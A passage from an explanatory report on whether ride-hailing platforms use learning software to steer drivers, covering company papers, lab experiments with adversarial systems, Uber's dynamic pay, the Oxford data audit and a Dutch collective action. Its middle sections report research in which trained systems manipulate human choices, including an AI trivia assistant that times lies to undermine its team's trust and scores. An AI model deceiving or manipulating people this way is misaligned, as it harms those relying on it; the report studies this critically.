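Bob's case also complicates the third part of the test for exploitation, which asks whether people lose by their own standard, because Bob objected beforehand but approves afterwards. A driver who has learned to think in daily totals might likewise defend the late nights. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, including the person's original ones and the final ones, and finds problems with all of them. One cautious rule permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result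 to having no system at all. This rule would protect Bob, but in some cases it would prevent the system from doing anything.

### What companies have published

Published papers show that platforms learn how workers respond to incentives, but they contain much less evidence that platforms search for each worker's biases.

Meituan's threshold bonuses come closest. Wu and colleagues cite research on income targets, and their software uses past records to rank couriers by expected response and predict each one's deliveries. But the software offers the same plan to every courier in an activity group. An attempt to calculate a separate plan for each of 3,000 couriers did not finish within three hours. In a simulation, using five groups achieved 94.6 per cent of what individual plans could, so a platform may gain little from individual plans.

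Uber's budget software also learns from how individuals behave. Chen and colleagues at Uber trained a model on A/B tests to estimate how incentives change what each user does. Their paper describes using these estimates to set the weekly city budgets, but not to choose offers for particular drivers.

*D3-Subsidy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi that adds a subsidy to a trip to make drivers more likely to accept it. The software deliberately ignores the driver's identity and bases the subsidy on features of the order, so two drivers in the same situation get the same amount. The paper gives fairness between drivers and the computing required as reasons to avoid very personal incentives. In a live A/B test, the system raised completed rides by 1.59 per cent without a larger budget, so a platform can evidently benefit from learned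 incentives without studying individual drivers' weaknesses.

Lyft's learned dispatch system, which brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, also uses impersonal data. According to Azagirre and colleagues, it represents a driver by place, time and local supply and demand, and its reward is the driver's earnings from the trip. It cannot learn from these inputs that one driver is easier to influence than another.

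*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer, 2025) goes further towards individual pay, presenting a method that sets the pay for each job using a learned estimate of the chance that a worker will accept it. In simulations with ride-hailing data, this earned the platform 8 per cent more than simpler pay rules when workers had weak location preferences and 20 per cent more when they had strong ones. The paper attributes the gain largely to avoiding "excessive compensation". However, a dislike of certain districts is an ordinary preference rather than a bias, and no platform is known to use the method.

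None of these papers describes an algorithm that uses a driver's history to select log-off prompts. The components all exist. Duolingo's bandit picks messages, Meituan uses couriers' records, and Uber estimates individual responses and has advertised for engineers to build behavioural models. It is an inference that a ride-hailing company has combined them. Even a patent would not prove it, since companies patent methods they never use. But companies choose what to publish, and one that had built such a system would have little reason to describe it.

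### What makes the learning harder

The figure of 236 log-offs assumes that every driver who stays brings in exactly $10. If the amount varies with a standard deviation of $8, the number rises to about 410. To check whether drivers who stay late on Friday simply work less on Saturday, the platform has to use commission over the following week as the reward. If weekly commission has a standard deviation of $100, detecting the same 80-cent difference takes about 245,000 log-offs per screen, roughly a thousand times the original 236.

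A large platform could collect that much data in about two weeks, but a small one could not. Noise therefore leads companies to use quick measures such as the next hour's commission, which miss later costs. It also makes prompts easier to learn about than bonuses. Wu and colleagues at Meituan calculate that a trial of nine bonus offers on five groups of couriers would take 18 weeks, longer than the campaign it was meant to guide.

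An experiment can mislead even with plenty of data. A driver who stays online after seeing a prompt may take trips that would have gone to a driver who saw a different screen, so the prompt appears to increase total commission when it has only shifted it between drivers. Chen and colleagues at Uber warn that results from tests on individuals may therefore not hold when everyone gets the same treatment.

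Experimenting with money is also expensive. Chen and colleagues at DiDi trained their system on past records because trial and error could use up the subsidy budget before the day ended. Such records provide little basis for predicting the effect of a tactic that nobody at the company has tried. Prompts cost almost nothing to test, so companies have less reason to avoid experimenting with them.

Drivers also learn how the system behaves. A driver who has seen "$10 short" on many nights may notice that there is always another round number. If the system sometimes offers a bonus at log-off, drivers have a reason to tap the log-off button when they don't intend to leave. The algorithm can adjust to both changes, but its old data become less useful as drivers adapt to it.

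### When keeping drivers protects them

A platform that drives its workers away loses their future commission, so rewarding the system for retaining them could discourage exploitation. Suppose a driver would bring in another $5,000 in commission before leaving. Compared with no message, the "$10 short" prompt adds an average of $1 each time it appears. The prompt loses money if more than one showing in 5,000 makes a driver quit, so even a small effect on quitting can make it unprofitable.

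The platform can see the extra commission from the prompt on the first night, but an increase in drivers quitting is much harder to detect. Suppose 20 per cent of drivers normally quit over several months, and showing them the prompt 50 times raises this to 21 per cent, the break-even rate. To detect that increase, the platform would have to follow about 25,600 drivers in each of two groups for the whole period.

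Optimizing for retention has changed how some systems behave. *Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, describes how Twitter used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, since users who get too many may turn them off. In a live experiment, the system improved retention. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give clickbait as an example of the same effect. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because it gets a click, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because users lose trust in the recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

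A long horizon protects users from clickbait, because clickbait harms them in a way that eventually reduces the system's reward, but it makes things worse for Bob, because turning him into a conspiracy theorist increases the later reward. Rewarding a system for retaining drivers therefore protects them only from harms that make them leave.

Many harms would not make a driver quit. A driver who loses $4 on a late night may never connect the loss with the prompt, or may blame slow business. One who has a car loan and no other job may notice and stay anyway. The risk of losing drivers also protects them less if they are easy to replace. If recruiting a new driver costs $500 and fully offsets the loss of the old one, the prompt remains profitable until one showing in 500 causes someone to quit, which is ten times the earlier limit.

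Departures also change who is left. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues let users become more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Drivers who find the prompts irritating might leave first, and the remaining workforce would respond to the prompts better than the original one. If instead the drivers who give in most often wear themselves out and leave first, the prompts would lose their effect, and the platform would have to keep finding new drivers who respond to them.

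## Experiments in which machines were trained to steer human choices

In the laboratory, researchers have built learning systems that search for human biases and tried them on people, but no published paper shows a ride-hailing company using one on its drivers. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained software to steer people's choices in three simple computer tasks. They gave the software a goal and a model of how people usually play, but no psychological theory.

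### Practising on a model of people

Reinforcement learning takes many training steps. Dezfouli and colleagues trained some of their systems for up to 900,000, which would have been impractical with volunteers, so they worked in three stages.

1. They took records of people doing the task in its ordinary form and trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. This kind of network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, so its predictions can reflect a person's whole history in the task.
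2. They froze the network and used it as a stand-in for people. A second system, which they call the adversary, practised on it by reinforcement learning and earned a reward when the stand-in's choices served the researchers' goal.
3. They tried the adversary on new people. In two of the tasks, the network followed each person's choices during play, and the adversary used the running summary to pick its next move.

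Training in the first stage makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the network gave to the choice $a$ that person $n$ made on turn $t$. A choice with a predicted probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a predicted probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3. The network learns any of people's regular habits that improve its predictions, although the formula doesn't refer to biases.

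### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In one task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decided before each choice whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Since the two squares had equal rewards, one might expect people to choose the target about half the time.

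The researchers trained the network on existing records of 484 people. They then tested the adversary on 157 others recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These people chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

The adversary did this mainly by placing rewards on the other square when people were unlikely to choose it. Suppose the network predicts a 90 per cent chance that someone will choose the target next. If the adversary puts a reward on the other square at that moment, the person has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the adversary placed all 25 rewards at such moments, the person would find only two or three of them, and the other square would seem to give a reward very rarely.

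Simulated games show how the adversary created these moments. It began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player consistently chose the target, the adversary rewarded it less often, which saved rewards for later and barely affected the player's choices. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and go straight back, so the adversary placed a reward on that square just after they left it.

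### Why practice on a textbook learner was not enough

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on 1,000 simulated players that used Q-learning. In its simplest form, this textbook method keeps an estimated value $Q$ for each option and moves it part of the way towards each new reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

They then tested each adversary on the other's practice partner. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target, including results from Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement.

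| Adversary trained on | Against a model of Q-learners | Against a model of people | Against real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% | not tested |
| People's choices | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

When tested on the model of people, the adversary trained on Q-learners raised the target's share only 8 points above an even split, while the one trained on people's choices raised it 26 points. The two had learned different tactics. The first needed only a few early rewards to keep the target's share at 70 to 80 per cent with Q-learners, and it left the other square's rewards until near the end. The second, playing against the model of people, began with frequent rewards on the target and used up the other square's rewards along the way.

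An adversary can exploit only the habits that appear in the model it trains against. A platform that trained its software on an economist's formula for drivers' behaviour might therefore get weak results, even if the formula described drivers fairly well on average. Records of real drivers would be more useful.

Real people chose the target less often than the network modelling them predicted. The people tested may have differed from those in the training data, or the adversary may have created situations that rarely arise in ordinary play, leaving the network with few relevant examples to learn from. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining the network on the new results and repeating the process.

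### Inducing errors and winning trust

Another task tested attention. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for nine out of ten of them but hold back for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it got no feedback on the person's performance. People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random. A new group of 139 people averaged 11.7 errors with the adversary's order.

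People in the random version mistakenly pressed the key more often later in the task, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It did not put them all there, probably because people would have stayed alert for a short cluster. Two extra errors in 350 turns is a small effect, but the adversary produced it using the same plan for everyone.

The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could pass any amount to a partner. The researchers tripled that amount, and the partner chose how much to return. The adversary played the partner. It had been trained on a model of 232 people who had faced random repayments. Those people generally passed more after a generous repayment.

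Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. At first it returned up to 75 per cent, even to people who had passed on very little. It then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

They trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. The gap in earnings was smaller than with the random partner or the selfish adversary. If someone sent it 10 units, which became 30, this adversary returned around 30 per cent, leaving each player with about 20. It also repaid generously in the early rounds to build trust, but used that trust to balance the earnings.

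### How much of this exploits a bias

The steering with the two squares may involve less bias than it seems. The adversary controlled which rewards people saw, and someone who has seen one square give rewards often and the other hardly ever has good reason to prefer the first. This is more like an app hiding a trip's destination than one using loss aversion. Trusting a partner who has repaid well for several rounds isn't obviously a mistake either. In the attention task, people could see every shape and knew what to do, so their extra errors are better evidence that a system can learn to exploit a human weakness.

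Dezfouli and colleagues describe the habits in their network as generalised versions of the familiar cognitive biases, but they leave the connection for future research. Their results show that a system can find ways to change people's choices without a theory, but not that their system rediscovered loss aversion or any other named bias.

In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) provide evidence on what people lose when they are steered. They won an international competition to influence choices in the same task, with two options and 25 rewards on each. Their entry was a rule they wrote by hand, on the theory that people like regular patterns. It rewarded every second click on the target at first, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. A click on the other option interrupted the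 pattern.

People facing this rule chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. A rule based on a good idea about people can therefore work as well as a learned policy. The rule's two versions beat a leading fixed schedule, which ignored what people did, by only about 5 percentage points. As with the attention task, much of the steering didn't depend on responding to what each person did.

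The participants were trying to collect as many rewards as possible, so their losses are unusually easy to identify. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6, a difference worth about three cents. Overall, people facing the rule earned no more than they could have expected from choosing at random.

The rule shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations, far more than the corrected average of 0.04 for published nudges. But a typical nudge changes how one decision is presented, whereas this rule controlled the result of every click for 100 turns. The comparison is therefore better evidence that controlling feedback is powerful than that a well-worded message is.

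### Predicting who will give in

A later paper, *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, ICML 2026), suggests that some people are much easier to steer than others. It uses networks of only four units to study the two-option and attention tasks. Networks this small often predict choices as well as larger ones do, as *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) had shown, and they are simple enough for researchers to see how they work.

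George and colleagues looked for each network's fixed points, the levels at which a preference would settle if the same event kept happening. For repeated choices of one option without a reward, the fixed point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds under an adversary, raising the chance of choosing that option from about 44 to 75 per cent. This suggests the adversary made people likely to stick with a choice even after the rewards stopped.

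In the attention task, the fixed point for shapes that people should ignore also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, yet Dezfouli and colleagues had found only about two extra errors per person. A fixed point is where a preference would end up after endless repetition, so it can move far while behaviour changes little.

The position of a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people. The roughly 36 per cent of people who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. Some of the correlation could be an artefact if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting level, because people with unusually low first readings tend to have higher ones next time, even without manipulation.

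George and colleagues propose using the same method to audit platforms. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour log, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. The auditor would need the logs, which the platform holds, but not access to the platform's software.

The auditor would also need to know how drivers normally behave. If a platform has steered its drivers for years, its records may contain no unsteered group for comparison, and drivers' habits also change with fuel prices, the season and competition. If the normal range covers 95 per cent of people, the test would falsely flag 5,000 out of 100,000 drivers on a platform that steered nobody. An unusual number of flags would therefore be better evidence of steering than any single flag. The method could also help a platform choose its targets,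 because it predicts who will be susceptible before any manipulation begins.

### Experiments with longer contact and other goals

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system could mislead people who had time to become suspicious. Seventy-five students played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three, with an AI assistant as a fourth member. After seeing everyone's answers, the students divided points among the four members according to how much they trusted each one, and the team scored the points given to members who had answered correctly.

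For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. It then used a model of how the team's trust would change to choose when to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong.

Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams whose assistant used a model learned from players' data. In the other 12, the assistant used a model based on psychological theory, and the fall was not statistically significant. An assistant that gives more wrong answers would lower scores even if it lied at random. No team had an assistant that did so, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from timing the lies well. But the assistant with the learned model did significantly more harm than the other, so data can be a better guide than a poor theory. The students gradually trusted that assistant less, but too late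 to avoid the damage.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to help people. Four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, a software manager divided units among them, and each player chose how much to keep and return. Whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent, but the game ended if the pool ran out. The researchers trained networks to imitate players, then trained the manager on those networks to maximise the players' total earnings.

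With 40 groups of new people, the manager produced earnings about 150 per cent higher than the best of three simple rules, and shared them more equally than that rule did. It usually cut off players who returned nothing for between one and five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. The researchers later wrote a simpler rule that imitated the manager and that they could explain to players. Players preferred this rule to a retrained manager, even though the manager produced higher earnings.

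In another experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings under the manager rose from the first game to the third, so experience did not weaken its influence. However, these players had little reason to resist, because they knew the manager's goal was to increase their earnings. The trivia teams, who had good reason to resist, did become more wary.

The operator also has to choose between immediate and later benefits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes software that learns which kind of AI help to show each person, aiming either for accurate decisions or for the person's own learning. According to Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, the software can show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. Withholding the answer may make decisions less accurate now but help the person learn.

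### From one-cent rewards to a night's driving

Laboratory participants have little reason to resist being steered. In the two-squares task they received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiley face, so being steered cost them almost nothing. Clicking the same square repeatedly also saved effort, and the task ended after 100 clicks. A driver deciding whether to work another hour, by contrast, might have $30 at stake, and can check a rival app or ask other drivers what they are offered.

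The adversary also decided whether each click earned a reward. A ride-hailing platform chooses which trips to offer and what to pay for them, but it doesn't control traffic or demand for rides. Unlike the adversary, though, it doesn't have to keep the rewards for two options equal, so it can pay more in districts where it wants drivers.

Platforms have far more data than these researchers did. The records of 484 people contain about 48,000 choices. In the records that Farber studied, New York's taxis made about 180 million trips a year. Drivers decided after each trip whether to keep working, so at that rate they made 48,000 decisions in under two and a half hours. Platforms can also run their own experiments. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) uses a randomised trial on a video platform, with four levels of financial reward and a control group, to learn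 how much to offer different users for uploading videos.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained software on recordings of people working with a partner. The software could learn ways to influence a partner by combining parts of different recordings, even if no single recording showed the whole method. A platform might likewise combine tactics it had tried separately.

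Musaffar and colleagues believe that their attack would be largely ineffective in real settings, partly because it needs immediate and accurate feedback. A ride-hailing app gets such feedback when a driver accepts a trip or logs off. The limitation therefore protects drivers less than it might protect a team of doctors who learn only months later whether a decision was right.

The tactics may not work outside the experiments. In the two-squares task, the adversary gave more rewards when someone began to stray from the target square. A platform that gave drivers a good trip just as they were about to leave might send them home sooner, since New York taxi drivers were more likely to stop after an unusually good hour. Software trained on drivers' own records could instead learn to avoid giving the best trips to drivers near the end of a shift.

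This would resemble the attention task, in which the adversary changed only the order of events. A platform can give a long evening trip to a driver who has just started and a short one to a driver who has been out for eight hours, although it can't save a passenger for later. If both drivers took turns starting late, each could earn the same over a month. The New York estimates suggest only a small effect on each driver, and no published evidence shows a platform doing this.

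## Whether algorithmic pay learns the least each driver will accept

A platform that assigns trips to drivers can also set the pay for each trip. When Uber started in the UK, it had little scope to vary pay between drivers. It charged passengers for time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, 20 per cent at first and later 25. Two drivers who made the same journey in the same traffic earned the same amount, and either could work out Uber's cut.

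Uber dropped this arrangement in stages. From 2020 it fixed a price before each trip, according to *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a campaign page by Worker Info Exchange International, which is now suing the company. Uber announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Binns and colleagues report that both depend on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, therefore changes from trip to trip.

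The TUC (2026), Britain's federation of trade unions, defines dynamic pay as variable and "potentially personalised" pay that an algorithm sets for a task. It wants the practice ended. Nobody disputes that Uber's pay is variable, but there is disagreement over whether Uber personalises it, and in particular whether its software works out the least each driver will accept.

### Estimating a driver's lowest price

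Economists call the lowest pay at which someone will take a job their reservation wage. Employers seldom know it, but an app that shows a price before each trip gets some evidence every time a driver accepts or refuses. From enough of these answers, software can estimate $a_i(p)$, the chance that driver $i$ accepts a given trip at pay $p$. If the passenger pays a fare $F$, and the platform loses that fare when the driver refuses, the most profitable offer is the one that maximises

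$$(F - p)\times a_i(p)$$

A lower offer leaves the platform more money if the driver accepts, but makes a refusal more likely. In the following invented example, the fare is £20 and the software has estimated how likely each of two drivers is to accept different offers.

| Offer | Driver A accepts | Platform's average gain | Driver B accepts | Platform's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 73% | £7.30 | 12% | £1.20 |
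| £11 | 88% | **£7.92** | 27% | £2.43 |
| £12 | 95% | £7.60 | 50% | £4.00 |
| £13 | 98% | £6.86 | 73% | £5.11 |
| £14 | 99% | £5.94 | 88% | **£5.28** |
| £15 | 99% | £4.95 | 95% | £4.75 |

The platform would offer A £11 and B £14 for the same trip. If it had to offer both the same amount, its best choice would be £13. Personal offers give A £2 less and B £1 more, and the platform's gain from making one offer to each driver rises from £11.97 to £13.20. Some drivers can do better under personalised pay, so a fall in average earnings is not a reliable test for it.

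The software needs far less data for this than for learning how one driver responds to a log-off prompt, because drivers answer many trip offers a day. For offers that a driver accepts about half the time, the standard error of the estimated midpoint is roughly

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of offers and $s$ measures how gradually acceptance rises with pay. In the example $s$ is about £1, so 100 such offers would place the midpoint within about 40p either way. The drivers whom Binns and colleagues studied averaged about 5,800 trips each. Real trips differ in length, destination and distance to the pickup, so the software would need more offers than this, or would have to combine one driver's answers with those of similar drivers.

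Acceptances are also an imperfect guide to what a driver wants. One driver told the Oxford researchers that after rejecting two jobs and then seeing no more, you naturally wonder "is the system trying to ignore me?" and accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". Software trained on those responses would record a driver who fears losing work as one who is content with low pay.

### What Uber has said about personal offers

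On an earnings call in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described the company's future focus as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He mentioned targeting trips by drivers' preferences and behavioural patterns. His remarks are good evidence that Uber uses individual behaviour somewhere in its decisions, but they don't establish that it offers one driver less than another for the same trip. Uber could be using behaviour to match drivers with trips they prefer, such as sending airport trips to drivers who like them, which can suit everyone.

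Uber told reporters that it does not use a driver's history of accepting and rejecting trips to personalise pay offers (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). If that is accurate, the mechanism in the example does not operate at Uber.

Even without personal profiles, the software could offer two drivers different pay for the same passenger. One may be further from the pickup, or the first may have refused and the software may have raised the offer before trying the second. To detect personalisation, an investigator would need records of refused as well as accepted offers, and would have to compare offers made at the same moment for near-identical trips. No published audit has done this for Uber.

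### What the Oxford audit found

Binns and colleagues came closer to answering this question than most outsiders could, because they worked from Uber's own records. In the UK and the EU, anyone can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them by making a data subject access request. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made these requests on behalf of 258 drivers. A response typically contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers cleaned and joined these files to reconstruct 1.5 million trips. Fifteen drivers helped them choose what to measure.

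| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting all time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only pickups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| What Uber keeps per hour on a trip, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before with the year after and are adjusted for inflation. Drivers earned 14 per cent less per hour of available time, but only 3 per cent less per hour that Uber pays for. These figures imply that the paid share of drivers' time fell from about 60 to 53 per cent. If it had stayed at 60 per cent, hourly pay would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14, so roughly four fifths of the loss came from extra waiting.

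That split fits poorly with the theory that software has pushed offers down to each driver's minimum, since such a system should mainly reduce what the trips pay. Longer waits could have a simpler cause, such as more drivers or fewer passengers, and drivers in the study blamed a recruitment drive. Having more drivers might itself make people accept lower offers, but this would happen in any crowded labour market.

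The change in Uber's share is harder to see in the averages. Suppose Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. Its mean share per trip is 25 per cent, the same as under the old system, but it keeps £17 of the £50, where a flat 25 per cent would give it £12.50. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the trip records, where Uber's share rose and drivers earned less per minute as fares per minute went up. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others.

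Uber has said that its take rate remained stable for many years, and its mean take rate supports this. But the amount it kept per hour on a trip rose by 38 per cent. This compares January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with March 2023 to October 2024. If the figures are not adjusted for inflation, as appears to be the case, inflation explains part of the rise. The year between the two periods is missing because Uber's files for that year did not contain the fares passengers paid.

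These results are strong evidence that Uber has separated drivers' pay from passengers' fares. They provide little evidence about whether Uber tailors pay to individual drivers, because a formula that ignores who is driving could produce the same take rates.

### Winners, losers and predictions

The audit also followed the 114 drivers who had monthly records throughout the year before and the year after. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Ninety-three earned less and 21 earned more. These figures do not appear to be adjusted for inflation. If they are not, the real fall was larger.

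The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, but their pay diverged afterwards. Some of that divergence follows from the grouping itself, because drivers were sorted by whether their pay rose or fell. Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in hours or experience, but the drivers who kept or increased their pay had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered.

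The theory predicts the opposite of this finding, since the selective driver in the invented example gets the better offers. But the finding doesn't rule the theory out, because drivers who receive good offers have more reason to accept them, and those who accept more trips spend less time waiting. Acceptance rates alone aren't enough to test the theory or these explanations, because they don't show what each refused offer would have paid.

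To measure how predictable pay was, the researchers trained models to predict it for each trip from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023, which means its total squared error was 55 times that of guessing the average.

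Binns and colleagues conclude that the knowledge drivers had built up may no longer help them. But a score of −54 is so extreme that it may reflect a change in how Uber recorded some variable, as well as a change in pay. Other results from the same exercise suggest this too. If dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless, models trained on old trips should have failed on trips from 2024, but one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 and one trained on 2017 trips did about as well.

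Pay was about as predictable under the new system as before. Models trained and tested on trips from the same year scored 0.86 for 2022, 0.86 for 2023 and 0.89 for 2024. Variables that describe the trip therefore account for most of the variation in pay, which limits how much of it can depend on the driver. But pay varies mostly because some trips are much longer than others, so a personal adjustment of £1 or £2 could easily fit within the remaining 11 to 14 per cent of the variation.

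### What a comparison over time cannot show

Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may also have changed in 2023, and drivers may have changed how they work. Some of the fall in pay might have happened even if Uber had kept time-and-distance rates.

Comparing cities that switched at different times could help solve this problem. If pay fell in London in March but held steady in Manchester until Manchester switched in June, the switch would be the likely cause. But Uber never published the dates for each region, and most of the drivers in the study worked in London. The drivers were also all volunteers and slightly younger than those in a 2019 study that used Uber's own data (58 per cent were under 40, compared with 52 per cent).

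### Collecting trips in the United States

American drivers have no general equivalent of the access request, so researchers there have had to collect data in other ways. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a web tool they built with a Colorado drivers' union to gather records of past trips and calculate take rates. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips.

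The union was first interested in broader questions, including whether platforms made misleading offers or stopped drivers from completing the trips they needed for a bonus. To study offers, drivers would have had to screenshot each one before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving. The group settled on take rates because it could measure them safely.

Because of that choice, FairFare's records can show how much of the passenger's money reached the driver but not which offers the driver turned down, so they can't be used to trace a reservation wage. Organisers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 Colorado law on transparency in ride-hailing, after a similar bill had failed the year before.

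A sample with fewer drivers and more trips per driver would have a different weakness. With 50,000 trips by three drivers, for example, an analyst could follow one person's pay closely over several years, but couldn't establish whether a platform systematically pays selective drivers more than compliant ones, because any difference among three people could have many causes.

### Pay that resembles gambling

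The legal scholar Veena Dubal objects to what she calls algorithmic wage discrimination, which is paying workers different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, through changing formulas that draw on detailed data, including data on how each person behaves. Her objection applies even if the software never finds the exact minimum a driver will accept, because drivers still can't tell what they will earn in an hour or why a colleague earned more for the same effort.

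Dubal also calls the result "algorithmic gamblification", and titled one essay on it *The House Always Wins*. Binns and colleagues also compare the work to gambling, writing that drivers "must now continuously gamble" without knowing how large a cut Uber takes. On this view, variable pay could keep drivers working, because those who occasionally get an excellent trip might stay out for the next one. B. F. Skinner similarly found that animals keep responding for a long time when food arrives after an unpredictable number of attempts, and slot machines pay out in a similar way.

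The comparison with slot machines is weaker for the decision to accept a trip. A slot machine takes the stake before it reveals the prize, but UK drivers see the price before they accept. One driver recalled Uber's reply to a complaint about a low payment: "you saw the upfront price, you took it". Drivers gamble when they wait for the next offer, but waiting can be a sound decision. A driver who turns down £8 because one offer in three pays £16 may do better than one who accepts everything.

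Evidence is mixed on whether unpredictable pay keeps drivers working longer. In Singapore, taxi drivers stayed out longer after a passenger cancelled or failed to appear, which looks a little like a gambler chasing losses. In New York, Thakral and Tô found that drivers became more likely to go home after an unusually good hour, the opposite of what we would expect if surprise gains kept them working. Lyft's earnings guarantee and pay disclosures led drivers to work longer, especially those who disliked uncertain income, for whom unpredictable pay is a reason to leave.

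None of these studies varied the unpredictability of pay while keeping its average the same, so none properly tested whether unpredictable pay hooks drivers. The case against unpredictable pay doesn't depend on the result of such a test, because irregular earnings can harm a driver who has to pay rent every month, even if the driver isn't hooked on them.

### The collective action in Amsterdam

Drivers have now taken the question to court. On 2 September 2026 a Dutch non-profit foundation, Stichting WIE International, filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court, as La Nación's *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema* reported the next day. The foundation had sent Uber a formal letter of demand in November 2025, according to *Invitation* (2025), a notice from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The foundation belongs to the same campaign as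 the group that obtained the data for the Oxford audit.

The claim covers everyone who has completed at least one Uber trip as a driver since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. Booth puts the number at about 241,000. The official extract of the writ, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, makes three allegations, all under European data protection law:

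- Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates trips by automated decisions without meaningful human involvement.
- It trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis, and told drivers too little about this.
- It sent their data to the United States without the required safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023.

The foundation wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data it used for them and compensate drivers. It also seeks the profit Uber made from the data. Drivers pay nothing to join. The litigation funder Innsworth Capital is financing the case and may receive up to 25 per cent of any compensation.

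WIE International commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' lost earnings from their trip records. Oxera's preliminary report found that 66.7 per cent of the UK drivers in its data had lost income, with an average loss of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48 per cent had lost income, with an average loss of €7,508. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the affected drivers' real hourly pay fell by £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

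These averages all exclude drivers who did not lose money. If a new pay system made half the drivers €7,500 a year better off and the other half €7,500 worse off, the average loss among those who lost would be €7,500, although drivers as a whole would have lost nothing. In the Dutch data, slightly more than half the drivers did not lose. The averages may be a reasonable basis for compensating individuals, but they don't measure the average effect of dynamic pay. The UK finding that two thirds of drivers lost fits the Oxford audit better, though both rely on records obtained by the same campaign.

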